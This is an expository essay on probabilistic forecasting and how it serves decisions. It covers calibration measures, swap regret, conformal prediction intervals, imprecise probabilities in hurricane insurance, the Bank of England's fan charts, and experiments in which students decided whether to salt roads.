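Swap regret is the most that a user could have gained on average by changing actions in hindsight. The usual definition requires the same change every time the user took a given action ("every time I protected, I should have done nothing"). *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which this restriction matters. Half the forecasts are 25% and the event never follows them, and the other half are 75% and the event always follows. A user with a threshold of 10% protects every time. Never protecting would be worse, so this user has no swap regret, although half of the protection was wasted. A user with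 a third action that is best only for forecasts near 25% would take it only when nothing happened, and would gain by swapping it for doing nothing. The theorem still holds with the restriction because it covers users with any number of actions.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) connects regret with scoring. Any decision problem gives a proper scoring rule, in which the forecaster's penalty is the loss to a user who acts on the forecast. Like the Brier score, such a score splits into a calibration part and a part for how informative the forecasts are. The calibration part is the user's regret, meaning how much less they would have lost by choosing the best response to each forecast value in hindsight. The paper also proves that if the reliability term of the Brier score shrinks to zero, so does the calibration part of every other bounded proper score. A forecaster can therefore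 protect every user with bounded losses from this regret without knowing their stakes.

Users with access to the record can also correct the forecasts themselves. Foster and Hart earlier proposed replacing each forecast of, say, 80% with the frequency of the event so far when the forecaster said 80%. In the long run, the replacements score at least as well as the original forecasts would have if relabelled perfectly in hindsight. So lasting miscalibration mainly harms people who take the forecasts at face value, because they either trust them or have no record to check.

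### Measuring the harm

No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much the remaining error could harm their decisions. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Hu and Wu show that it can greatly overstate the harm. In their example, it rains on 20% of the days when the forecast is 40% and on 80% of the days when the forecast is 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but it does no harm to someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the observed frequency.

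They instead propose Calibration Decision Loss, the largest average gain any user could get from having the forecasts calibrated, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It covers every possible decision, but the cost–loss users of the previous section are enough to approximate it. A user with threshold c and a possible loss of 1 would gain |q − c| on each forecast where c lies between p and q, and nothing on the rest. If M is the highest average gain for any c, then Calibration Decision Loss is between M and 2M. In the umbrella example, users with thresholds just below 40% or just above 60% lose the most, almost 0.2 on half the days, so M is 0.1.

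Expected calibration error and Calibration Decision Loss differ most when many small errors are spread over the whole scale. Suppose a forecaster overstates every probability by 10 percentage points, with forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The expected calibration error is about 0.1. But a user with a given threshold makes wrong decisions only on the tenth of forecasts just above it, and loses an average of 0.05 on those, or 0.005 averaged over all forecasts. Hu and Wu prove that Calibration Decision Loss is never more than twice the expected calibration error and can be as small as the square of that error.

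Either measure is difficult to estimate from a record of forecasts, because a forecaster who states 37.2% one night and 41.8% the next may never repeat a number. Each stated probability then applies to only one night, so its observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and in hindsight every response can be replaced with the best one for that night's outcome. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. This forecaster appears to have a Calibration Decision Loss of at least 1/9 in a sample of any size.

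Most people measure calibration by grouping similar forecasts into bins, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, and the result depends on the number of bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid bins by sorting the forecasts by size and multiplying the errors of neighbours. If events forecast at about 80% happen 65% of the time, each error (outcome minus forecast) averages about −0.15, and the product of two neighbouring errors averages about 0.0225, the square of the miscalibration. For a calibrated forecaster, the products average zero. In expectation, this method never overstates the squared calibration error. It can understate it badly if the miscalibration jumps up and down between nearly identical forecasts, and Chatterjee and Barber show that no method can rule out large errors without some assumption about how miscalibration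 varies between similar forecasts.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, require a calibration measure to be testable, meaning that a limited record is enough to estimate it, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees a small loss to users. Their cutoff calibration error checks calibration over ranges of stated probabilities. It is testable, but Bairaktari and colleagues point out that its guarantee either covers only replacement rules that preserve the order of the forecasts or weakens as the number of possible actions grows.

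Bairaktari and colleagues get both properties by having users randomly round each forecast to a grid before acting. With a grid of tenths, 37% becomes 40% with probability 0.7 and 30% with probability 0.3, so the average is still 37%. Many forecasts now share each grid point, and the new measure is roughly the loss to the worst-affected cost–loss user of the rounded forecasts. The grid is coarser when miscalibration is larger. A user who rounds this way has a swap regret of at most four times the measure, whatever the decision. Halving the error in estimating the measure takes about four times as many forecasts, compared with eight times for the best earlier measures that protect all users. However, rounding removes some of the detail in the forecasts.

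### Calibration for particular decisions

Full calibration becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. A model that gives probabilities for ten skin diseases produces ten numbers for each patient, and checking its calibration means finding groups of patients who were given the same ten numbers. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, note that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. They propose a weaker condition, decision calibration, which requires only that, for a chosen set of decisions, users can correctly calculate their average loss from the forecasts before the outcomes are known.

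The overconfident forecaster at the start of this section fails this test, since the town expected to lose 2.3 a night and lost 25. A forecaster who passes it guarantees that users can budget correctly and that they can't do better by acting as though they had the stakes of any other user in the set. Both guarantees hold only on average over all cases, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading them as promises about individual decisions.

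A slightly stricter version is easy to check for a user with a few possible actions. The user groups the occasions by the action that the forecast recommends, then compares the average forecast with the average outcome in each group. Suppose a grower with a threshold of 20% protects the crop on 30 nights with a stated 40% chance of frost and 20 nights with a stated 80% chance. The average stated probability is 56%. If frost comes on 15 of the first 30 nights and 13 of the other 20, the frequencies are 50% and 65%, so neither forecast is calibrated. But frost comes on 28 of the 50 nights overall, which is also 56%, so the forecasts pass the grower's check on these nights.

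Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that passing these checks is enough to justify acting on the forecasts at face value. They imagine a cautious user who knows only that the forecasts pass the checks and wants the decision rule with the best average result in the worst situation the checks allow. Acting at face value gives the same average result in every situation they allow, because that result depends only on the group averages, which the checks fix. In one of these situations the forecasts are fully calibrated and no other rule does better, so every other rule's worst case is at least as bad as the result of acting at face value.

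This result is stronger than having no swap regret, which compares the user's choices only with rules that swap one action for another. The result assumes that the user cares about the average outcome and has a finite number of actions. The grower could still gain from knowing the true frequencies if the decision changed. With a threshold of 60%, for example, the forecasts would fall into different groups, so the grower would need a new check.

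A cautious user should rely less on forecasts that fail this test. If they are calibrated only within broad bins, the best cautious rule is to act on the bin's average. If only their overall average is right, the best cautious rule is to ignore the individual forecasts and act on that average. For cases in between, Kiyani and colleagues calculate a worst-case probability for each forecast and act on that. They tested this method on a neural network's forecasts of bicycle hire. Compared with taking the forecasts at face value, it lowered the average payoff from 0.474 to 0.463 on ordinary data. It raised the payoff from 0.393 to 0.412 when they changed the outcomes to hurt face-value users as much as the known calibration properties allowed. That is an artificial worst case, so the gain matters only to users who fear something like it.

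*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared ECMWF's ensemble with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, in simulated decisions about frost protection, using real weather forecasts from 2021. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar continuous ranked probability scores for temperature. But with the AI model, the gap between expected and actual costs was up to 19% smaller for hardy crops, which suffer only in severe cold, and up to 15% larger for sensitive crops. Actual costs were also up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

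The actual costs are probably more informative than the gaps, because Raeth and Ludwig measured the gap separately for each forecast. Even perfect probabilities leave a gap on a single night, when a crop either freezes or doesn't. Raeth and Ludwig also invented the cost functions and checked each model against a different weather dataset. Still, users who know their own costs have good reason to compare forecasts on their own decisions.

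### Conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version of conformal prediction, called split conformal prediction. For 90% intervals around a temperature forecast, it works as follows:

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the past data and hold out the rest, say 99 nights.
2. Forecast each of the 99 nights and record the size of the miss.
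3. Sort the misses and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n held-out cases, this is number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add and subtract that miss from each new forecast.

If the 90th smallest of 99 earlier misses is 2°C, a forecast of 2.5°C becomes an interval from 0.5°C to 4.5°C. If tonight is drawn from the same conditions, its miss is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the earlier ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This holds even if the misses don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

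A bad model gets the same coverage guarantee as a good one, but with wider intervals. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) explains that better forecasts leave smaller misses and so give narrower intervals. With fewer than nine held-out cases, the rule requires a miss larger than any on the list, so the 90% interval is infinite. With 99, the long-run coverage from a particular set of held-out cases is typically within about three percentage points of 90%.

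### Average and case-by-case coverage

As in the example of the hospital's patients, this 90% is only an average over all cases. Suppose nine-tenths of nights are easy to forecast and one-tenth are hard, with bell-shaped errors. The same interval of ±2°C on every night then gives these results:

| Nights | Share | Standard deviation of error | Coverage of ±2°C | Interval needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
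| Easy | 90% | 1.02°C | 95% | ±1.7°C |
| Hard | 10% | 3.35°C | 45% | ±5.5°C |

Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which matches the stated level. But on a hard night the interval contains the outcome only 45% of the time. If the forecast is 2.5°C, the interval stays above freezing on both kinds of night. A town that takes the 90% to apply to tonight will conclude that the chance of frost is at most 10% and leave the roads unsalted. The chance is below 1% on an easy night, but on a hard night it is 23%, and the mistake costs an average of 13. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same mistake appears in some applied papers, which describe these intervals as "personalized" or "individualized".

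Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every kind of case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. A new patient may have a combination of age, history and symptoms that nobody in the data had, and the data can't rule out that patients with that combination respond differently from all the others. When features vary continuously, a method that guards against every such possibility has to give intervals of infinite average length.

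Even a weaker guarantee requires wide intervals. Suppose we want 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to get this is to require 99% coverage overall. Then only 1% of cases are misses, and even if they all fall in a group that makes up a tenth of cases, that group still has 90% coverage. In the example above, this means using ±5.5°C every night, more than three times the width that the easy nights need. Barber and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can do much better.

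A forecaster who can tell hard nights from easy ones in advance can run the procedure separately on each group. The intervals become ±1.7°C on easy nights and ±5.5°C on hard ones, with 90% coverage in both groups, and their average width is hardly larger than before. But each group needs enough held-out cases of its own.

Another approach lets the interval width vary continuously. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) combines conformal prediction with a model that estimates a low and a high percentile for each case. It uses held-out data to determine how much to widen or narrow that range. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average, but it will usually be more even across cases if the model has learned which ones are hard.

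### When conditions change

Conformal guarantees can fail when new cases differ from the held-out ones. If forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1°C in the held-out winter, a 90% interval is about ±1.6°C. If a more changeable winter raises the standard deviation to 1.5°C, the same interval covers only 73% of outcomes. Stated probabilities can become miscalibrated in the same way, because a forecaster's past record is a guide only to similar conditions.

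One of the two kinds of repair that Hullman and colleagues describe is to give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones, which requires knowing how the mix of cases has changed. For example, if hard nights have become twice as common, their misses should count for more. This reweighting doesn't help if errors have grown for every kind of night.

The other repair adjusts the interval as outcomes arrive. For 90% coverage, one could widen it by nine small steps after each miss and narrow it by one step after each hit. The width stops drifting when there are nine hits for every miss, so coverage tends towards 90% even if conditions keep changing. But the intervals may be too narrow for a while after a sudden change, and the user has to learn the outcomes soon enough to respond. The 90% is also an average over time, so it isn't guaranteed on any particular night.

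### What calibration leaves out

Regret compares different uses of the same forecast, so it can be zero even when the forecast is almost useless. The grower for whom protection costs 20 and frost costs 100 has no regret with either the calibrated forecaster who always states 30% or the miscalibrated one who stated 10%, 40% or 80%. But over the 100 nights, the grower's costs are a quarter lower with the miscalibrated forecaster.

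A long calibrated record is not enough to show that a forecaster has any expertise, because a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who sees only past forecasts and outcomes can achieve calibration in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. Hu and Wu explain why this requires randomness. If the opponent could predict the stated chance of rain, they could choose rain whenever it was 50% or less and dry weather otherwise, and the forecaster would be badly wrong every time. The forecaster avoids this by drawing the number at random after the opponent has chosen.

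Calibration also does not determine which of two forecasters to use. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated series of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score. Since every decision problem has its own score, users with different stakes may reasonably prefer different calibrated forecasters.

A decision-maker may also do better with two calibrated forecasts than with either alone. Suppose that half of all nights are clear and half are still, independently of each other, and that frost comes exactly when a night is both. One forecaster sees only the clouds and states 50% on clear nights and 0% on cloudy ones. The other sees only the wind and states 50% on still nights and 0% on windy ones. Both are calibrated. The grower who uses either forecast alone protects on half of all nights, at an average cost of 10.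 But frost is certain when both forecasters state 50% and impossible otherwise, so the grower who uses both protects on only a quarter of nights, at an average cost of 5.

The grower could work this out without any record of frosts, from the calibration of the two forecasters and how often each pair of forecasts occurs. Frost comes on half of the nights when the first forecaster states 50%, and never when the second states 0%, so it must come whenever both state 50%. Calibration usually leaves several possibilities open. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) proposes judging each way of using the forecasts by its result in the worst of those possibilities.

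## Whether a probability needs error bars of its own

Forecasters sometimes give a range for the probability itself, such as a 30% chance of frost tonight, give or take 10 percentage points. The range may mean that some weather models give 20% and others 40%, or that the 30% is estimated from only a few winters of records. It still isn't obvious what the range adds, because people will observe only whether frost comes, and not a true probability to compare with the 30%.

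### Why one decision needs only the average

Suppose the forecaster trusts two models equally, and they put the chance of frost at 20% and 40%. Frost on unsalted roads costs the town 100, so leaving them unsalted costs an average of 20 if the first model is right and 40 if the second is. The overall average is 30, exactly as if the forecaster had said 30% and nothing more. In general, if r is the unknown probability and L is the loss, the expected loss without protection is

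E(rL) = L × E(r)

and only the average of r counts. Risk aversion doesn't change this. A council that dreads a large loss can treat frost as costing 300 instead of 100, but it still multiplies that figure by the average probability. So a wider spread around the forecast temperature changes the chance of frost, and with it the decision, while a wider spread around the chance of frost changes nothing if the average stays the same.

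A forecaster who ignores the spread can still get the average wrong. If frost occurs in none of five runs of a weather model, forecasters usually put its probability at 0%. Katz and Ehrendorfer (2004), in *Bayesian approach to decision making using ensemble weather forecasts*, point out that this ignores the uncertainty in estimating a probability from a few runs, and amounts to assuming in advance that the forecasts are nearly perfect. If every probability from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, then k frosts in n runs give an average of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of frost is then 1/7, or 14%, after no frosts in five runs, so the town should salt, but only 2% after no frosts in 50 runs, so it shouldn't. Katz and Ehrendorfer found that, with more plausible starting beliefs, the size of an ensemble affected calibration and economic value less than earlier studies had suggested.

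### Two forecasters who both say 30%

The spread matters more directly when the same unknown rate governs several events. Suppose the town is considering a new type of ice sensor, and two forecasters both say that a sensor has a 30% chance of failing in its first winter. The first forecaster's evidence is roughly equivalent to seeing 3 of 10 sensors fail, while the second's is equivalent to seeing 300 of 1,000 fail. Statisticians usually describe such beliefs about a rate with a beta distribution, here Beta(3, 7) and Beta(300, 700). The average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), and each new observation adds 1 to a if the sensor fails or 1 to b if it doesn't.

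| | Beta(3, 7) | Beta(300, 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sensor fails | 30% | 30% |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| Chance of failure after seeing one more fail | 36% | 30.1% |
| Chance that two sensors both fail | 10.9% | 9.0% |
| Failures among 100 sensors (average ± standard deviation) | 30 ± 14.5 | 30 ± 4.8 |

The third row comes from the updating rule, which gives 4/11, or 36%, for the first forecaster and 301/1,001, or 30.1%, for the second. The fourth row, the chance that both sensors fail, is the chance that one fails times the chance that the other fails once the first has failed. That is 0.3 × 0.364 for the first forecaster and 0.3 × 0.301 for the second. If the town is buying a second sensor as a backup, its chance of losing both is about a fifth higher on the first forecaster's figures than on the second's.

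With 100 sensors the difference is much larger. A town budgeting for two standard deviations above the average should set aside money for 40 replacements if it believes the second forecaster, and 59 if it believes the first. Buying more sensors averages out the chance variation among individual sensors, but not a mistake about the rate, because that mistake affects all of them.

The spread also determines how much more evidence is worth. Suppose protecting against the failure of one sensor costs 33, and a failure without protection costs 100. At 30%, both forecasters would advise against protection. But suppose the town could test another sensor first. The first forecaster gives that sensor a 30% chance of failing the test. A failure would raise the forecaster's probability to 36.4%, and buying protection would then save 3.4 on average. The test is worth 30% of that, or about 1. It is worth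 nothing to the second forecaster, because no single result could change the decision.

An ordinary calibration check can't distinguish these two kinds of forecast, since failures may follow 30% of the time with both, but a check on pairs of sensors could. Over many types of sensor, a forecaster whose actual belief is Beta(3, 7) for each type should see both sensors in a pair fail 10.9% of the time.

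### Weight of evidence and resilience

The two forecasters differ in what philosophers call the "weight of evidence". *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* traces the term to Charles Peirce in 1878 and credits John Maynard Keynes with popularising it in 1921. More weight makes people surer of a probability even if the probability stays the same. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described a related property, resilience, which is how little a probability would move in response to new evidence. James Joyce, another philosopher, has argued that someone with precise probabilities can represent the weight of their evidence by how resilient those probabilities are.

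This gives "30%, give or take 14" a practical meaning. If the first forecaster could watch thousands of sensors, their probability would settle close to the actual failure rate, and 14 points is the typical distance they should expect it to move. (Weight also matters when combining several people's probabilities.)

More evidence can widen the range around a probability. Someone whose belief about a failure rate is Beta(1, 9) would put the rate at 10%, give or take 9 points. After seeing one failure, they would put it at 18%, give or take 11 points, because the failure was a surprise. The width of a range is therefore only a rough guide to how much evidence lies behind it.

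### When the evidence supports only a range

A beta distribution has exact parameters, and the first forecaster might find it hard to explain why they chose 3 and 7 rather than 2 and 5. They could put probabilities on those parameters too, but then they would have to justify the new probabilities. Whenever they stop, the layers average out to a single probability for tonight. Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that thin evidence doesn't support any single probability. They think a person may reasonably hold a set of probabilities, such as everything from 20% to 40%, without weighting them or regarding any as the best estimate. They call such sets imprecise probabilities.

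Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, give the example of three weather services that put the chance of rain at 30%, 50% and 80%, an average of 53%. Forecasts of 50%, 53% and 57% have the same average, so someone maximising expected utility would act the same way in both cases. Roussos and colleagues think this throws away useful information, since the spread shows how unsettled the science is. But considering the full range can be unhelpful too. An umbrella is unnecessary at 30% but needed at 80%, so a cautious person who always considers the whole range would carry one most of the time.

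People who favor precise probabilities can reply that the person still has to decide about the umbrella, and that the average is the right basis for a single decision if the weights are correct. The case for a range is therefore strongest when there is little reason to trust the weights.

### Hurricane insurance

Hurricane insurance is one such case. Insurers can't price it from past claims, as they do with car insurance, because large hurricanes are too rare. The main US record holds about 300 storms that reached the Atlantic coast, a third of them major. UK regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to fail no more than once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable data. Insurers therefore buy forecasts from modelling firms. One of the largest, Risk Management Solutions, has 13 models that reflect different scientific views, and averages them, weighting each by how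 well it would have predicted past periods.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* argues that these weights are unreliable because they depend on the same short record and on which scoring rule the firm chooses. Insurers told its authors they share this worry. Some inflate the average probability, for example by doubling it, but they have no principled way to choose how much to inflate it.

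As an alternative, the paper proposes the confidence approach, which the decision theorist Brian Hill developed. The insurer starts with a narrow range for the probability and builds wider ranges around it. Its confidence can't fall as the ranges widen, so it can sort them into low, medium and high confidence. It then decides how much is at stake and how much confidence those stakes require, and applies a decision rule to the narrowest range with that level of confidence.

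In the paper's invented example, an insurer sells one policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in a given year. It has to hold $100,000 in capital, which costs it 5%, or $5,000. The lowest premium it can charge is therefore $5,000 plus $100,000 times the probability of a hurricane. Ten models give probabilities between 0.61% and 0.92%, and the one with the best score gives 0.70%. The insurer adds the other models in order of their scores. It needs five models for medium confidence and nine for high confidence, and it uses the highest probability in the range:

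| Basis for the price | Probability | Lowest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (best model only) | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence (five models) | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence (nine models) | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Highest of all ten models | 0.92% | $5,920 |
| Doubled average | 1.44% | $6,440 |

This insurer considers its stakes moderately high, because the policy is its whole business, so it requires medium confidence. Its premium of $5,760 is slightly higher than the one based on the weighted average and much lower than the one based on double that average. The gaps look small next to the full premiums because the cost of capital makes up most of each one. If 20 policies shared that cost, the premiums would be $970 with the weighted average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with the doubled average. Sharing the cost only makes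 sense if one hurricane can't trigger many of the policies at once. Doubling the average gives a higher premium than even the most pessimistic model would justify.

The example doesn't show that the approach would make an insurer better off, because the model outputs are invented and there are no claims to compare the prices with. Part of the insurers' caution also makes sense without the approach. A company that prices hundreds of policies with the same models is like the town with 100 sensors, because one error in the models would affect all its policies. If it fears bankruptcy, it has reason to charge for that risk even if it uses a single precise probability distribution.

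### The price of caution

The last step's rule of using the worst probability in the range is called maxmin expected utility. It works like the worst-case rule for prediction sets, but with a set of probabilities instead of outcomes. Economists often apply it to a fixed set of probabilities, whatever the stakes.

The main objection is that this spends too much on caution. Suppose the models put tonight's chance of frost anywhere from 2% to 12%, with an average of 5%. Salting costs £10,000, and the average loss without salt would be £12,000 if the chance were 12%, so the town salts. If 5% is right, the town spends £10,000 to avoid an average loss of £5,000, and over 100 such nights it wastes £500,000. The problem gets worse as the set grows. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* accepts that with a large set, many such rules would stop insurers from selling much of the hurricane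 cover they sell today. A small set avoids this but may leave out uncertainty that matters.

In the confidence approach, the stakes determine which range of probabilities to use. The town might use a narrow range of 4% to 7% for an ordinary road and leave it unsalted, but use the full range for the only road to a hospital and salt it. This departs from expected utility. If the costs of salting and of frost were both a thousand times larger, someone minimising the average cost would make the same decision, but someone using the confidence approach might not. A critic could say that higher stakes should already be reflected in the size of the losses, or in the council's aversion to large ones. Supporters think the stakes should also affect how much the council allows for the science being unsettled.

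The approach still needs a lot of judgement. In the hurricane example, the insurer first set the threshold for high confidence at eight models, then raised it to nine because the eighth model was built for another region. A company that required high confidence would have charged $5,860 before the change and $5,910 after. The advantage over doubling the average is that the company can make these choices once, with reasons, and apply them to every policy.

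The models may also all be wrong in the same way. Some climate scientists argue that an ensemble of climate models gives only a minimum range of uncertainty, because exploring more possibilities would probably widen it. If they are right, even the widest range of model results deserves little confidence, and the approach requires a wider range for a high-stakes decision. In the extreme case, that range runs from 0% to 100%, which gives no guidance.

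The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the United Nations, has accounted for doubts about climate models by lowering its stated probabilities. Its 2013 report described the range that held the middle 90% of model results as "likely" (a probability above 66%) instead of "very likely" (above 90%). *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* suggests that the panel instead state a confidence level alongside each probability, for example by calling a result "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence. Readers could then tell how much of the caution came from the models and how much from doubts about them.

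### What error bars leave out

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised governments for publishing exact predictions of a policy's effects when the evidence is weak, a habit Manski calls incredible certitude. Manski's *Communicating Uncertainty in Policy Analysis* suggests that the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, could have given the 10th and 90th percentiles of its forecast for the 2017 health care bill. It also suggests charting the full distribution, as the Bank of England does.

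Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, objects that error bars cover only uncertainty that has already been modelled. The probability attached to an interval depends on a series of modelling choices that nobody can verify, and the uncertainty in those choices cannot itself be quantified. By Recht's count, only a couple of the many sources of uncertainty that Manski lists can be quantified. Recht also doubts that intervals would change much policy. Knowing the chance of rain helps people decide whether to take an umbrella, but it is less clear what a finance minister should do differently on learning that growth has a 95% probability of being between 0% and 7%.

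*Qualitative Forecasts* (Recht, 2026) goes further, arguing that "you can't assign a probability to a story you couldn't envision." Recht wants organisations to spend more effort imagining how their plans could fail and how they would recover, and worries that probabilities discourage this, because after a disaster a forecaster can always say there was a chance of it and so need not learn anything.

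A user doesn't have to verify the modelling choices behind an interval if there is a long record of how often such intervals contained the outcome. That record can also show that a probabilistic forecaster was wrong, for example if their 90% intervals missed half the time over a long run. Checking the record works best for something like daily temperature. A one-off health care reform has no such record, and for an economy hit by a new kind of shock the record may mislead because, as Recht (2026) writes in *Beyond the Forecast*, prediction intervals use past quantiles as estimates of future ones.

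Certainty equivalence gives some support to Recht's doubt about policy, since a central bank that minimises squared misses from its inflation target can often ignore the width of the forecast distribution. But if the distribution is lopsided, with inflation much more likely to be far above the most likely figure than far below it, the average is higher than that figure, and the bank should base its policy on the average.

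### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England, which Manski cited as a good example, has since moved part of the way towards Recht's position. Its fan charts show a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands, which cover stated shares of the probability and widen further into the future. For years, the committee that sets interest rates adjusted the bands by judgement, making a fan lopsided when it thought the risks were lopsided. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the fans were relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for economic growth. A statistical method did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

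Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. According to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024), the review called for the Bank to drop its fan charts, describe uncertainty more qualitatively and add scenarios to its central forecast. MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts* reports that the Bank accepted all the recommendations. In *Central bank communications and uncertainty*, Lombardelli (2025), one of the Bank's deputy governors, argued for the change on the grounds that fan charts show uncertainty powerfully but do little to explain how and why the economy might differ from the forecast. A scenario can explain this and show how interest rates might respond.

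But Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, announced that the Bank would keep its fan charts "for now", using only the size of its past forecast errors. The committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the charts. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July still had fans of this kind and warned that they did not show the skew of the risks, although the committee thought that high inflation was a bigger risk than low inflation. So the Bank has kept the width of the fan, which may have little bearing on the best interest rate, and dropped the skew, which can matter a good deal.

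The Bank now uses scenarios for that purpose. The July report projected inflation of 2.6% in the third quarter of 2027, with 2.4% in a "milder" scenario and 4.1% in an "adverse" one. Readers can see that the risks the Bank has in mind are mostly of higher inflation, but they can't tell how likely 4.1% is, because the Bank attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

Alan Taylor, a member of the rate-setting committee, makes this point in *Central reservations* (2026). Two months earlier, with war in the Middle East disrupting energy supplies, the Bank had published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor argues that scenarios can't provide a baseline probability distribution or replace a view of the most likely path. He says the fan chart got its poor reputation mainly because the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong, and because it mixed statistics from past errors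 with ad hoc judgement.

Later events partly supported both sides. The July report's adverse scenario assumed gas prices about 60% above the central path and oil prices about 30% above it. By late October, according to the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), gas futures had risen by an average of about 65% since July and oil futures by about 20%. The Bank now expected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027. The adverse scenario had given households a fair description of what was coming, which a fan chart based on past errors could not have done. But to decide whether to pay extra for a fixed-rate mortgage, a household also needed to know how likely that scenario was.

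## Whether people decide better when told the uncertainty

The cost–loss rule shows the value of a stated uncertainty to someone who uses it perfectly. Few people do, and forecasters have often withheld their uncertainty for fear that the public would misunderstand it. Decades of psychological research have documented the mistakes people make with probabilities, but most of it compared their decisions with perfect ones. Whether people do better with the uncertainty than without it matters more to a forecaster, and *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review of experiments on weather decisions, finds this comparison more encouraging.

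### Salting roads for money

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, asked 51 students at Pennsylvania State University to decide each night whether to salt the roads of an imaginary city. The students played three games of 30 nights, starting each with 30,000 tokens. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. The penalty for a freeze on unsalted roads ranged from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday, so the probability of freezing above which salting was worthwhile varied between 50% and 10%. Each student received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left over from one of the three games.

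All the students saw the same forecasts of the nightly low, followed by the same temperatures. One group of 17 knew only that the forecasts missed by about 2°F on average. Another 19 also saw a standard error for each night, and the remaining 15 saw both the standard error and the chance of freezing.

| What the students saw | Expected profit per game | Actual profit per game |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 14,180 | 14,530 |
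| Point forecast and standard error | 15,590 | 14,530 |
| Point forecast, standard error and chance of freezing | 15,840 | 14,690 |

The students who saw each night's uncertainty had expected profits 10% to 12% higher, and the variance of their profits was almost 30% lower. Expected profit is what a student's decisions would have earned on average over all the temperatures that could have followed the forecasts. Telling students the chance of freezing added little once they had the standard error.

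Actual profits hardly differed between the groups. This is only weak evidence against the result, because everyone faced the same 90 temperatures. One unlikely freeze could lower a whole group's profits, and recruiting more students would not have averaged this out.

The benefit was largest in the first game and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level in the third. One reason, according to Roulston and colleagues, is that following the cost–loss rule and simply salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have led to different decisions on six nights in the first game, but on only two in the second and three in the third. The students may also have learned from experience or become tired.

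The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her students have since run several versions of this task. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes one with 304 students at the University of Washington. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so salting was the best choice whenever the chance of a freeze was 17% or more. The students decided whether to salt on each of 120 nights, and were paid a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above what they would have had by salting every night. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and by twice as much on the other half.

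Some students saw only a forecast temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group saw the temperature with advice to salt or not to salt, which a computer worked out from the 17% threshold. The table shows how much worse than the best possible decisions each group did per night, among the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first:

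| What the students saw | Shortfall with smaller errors | Shortfall with larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

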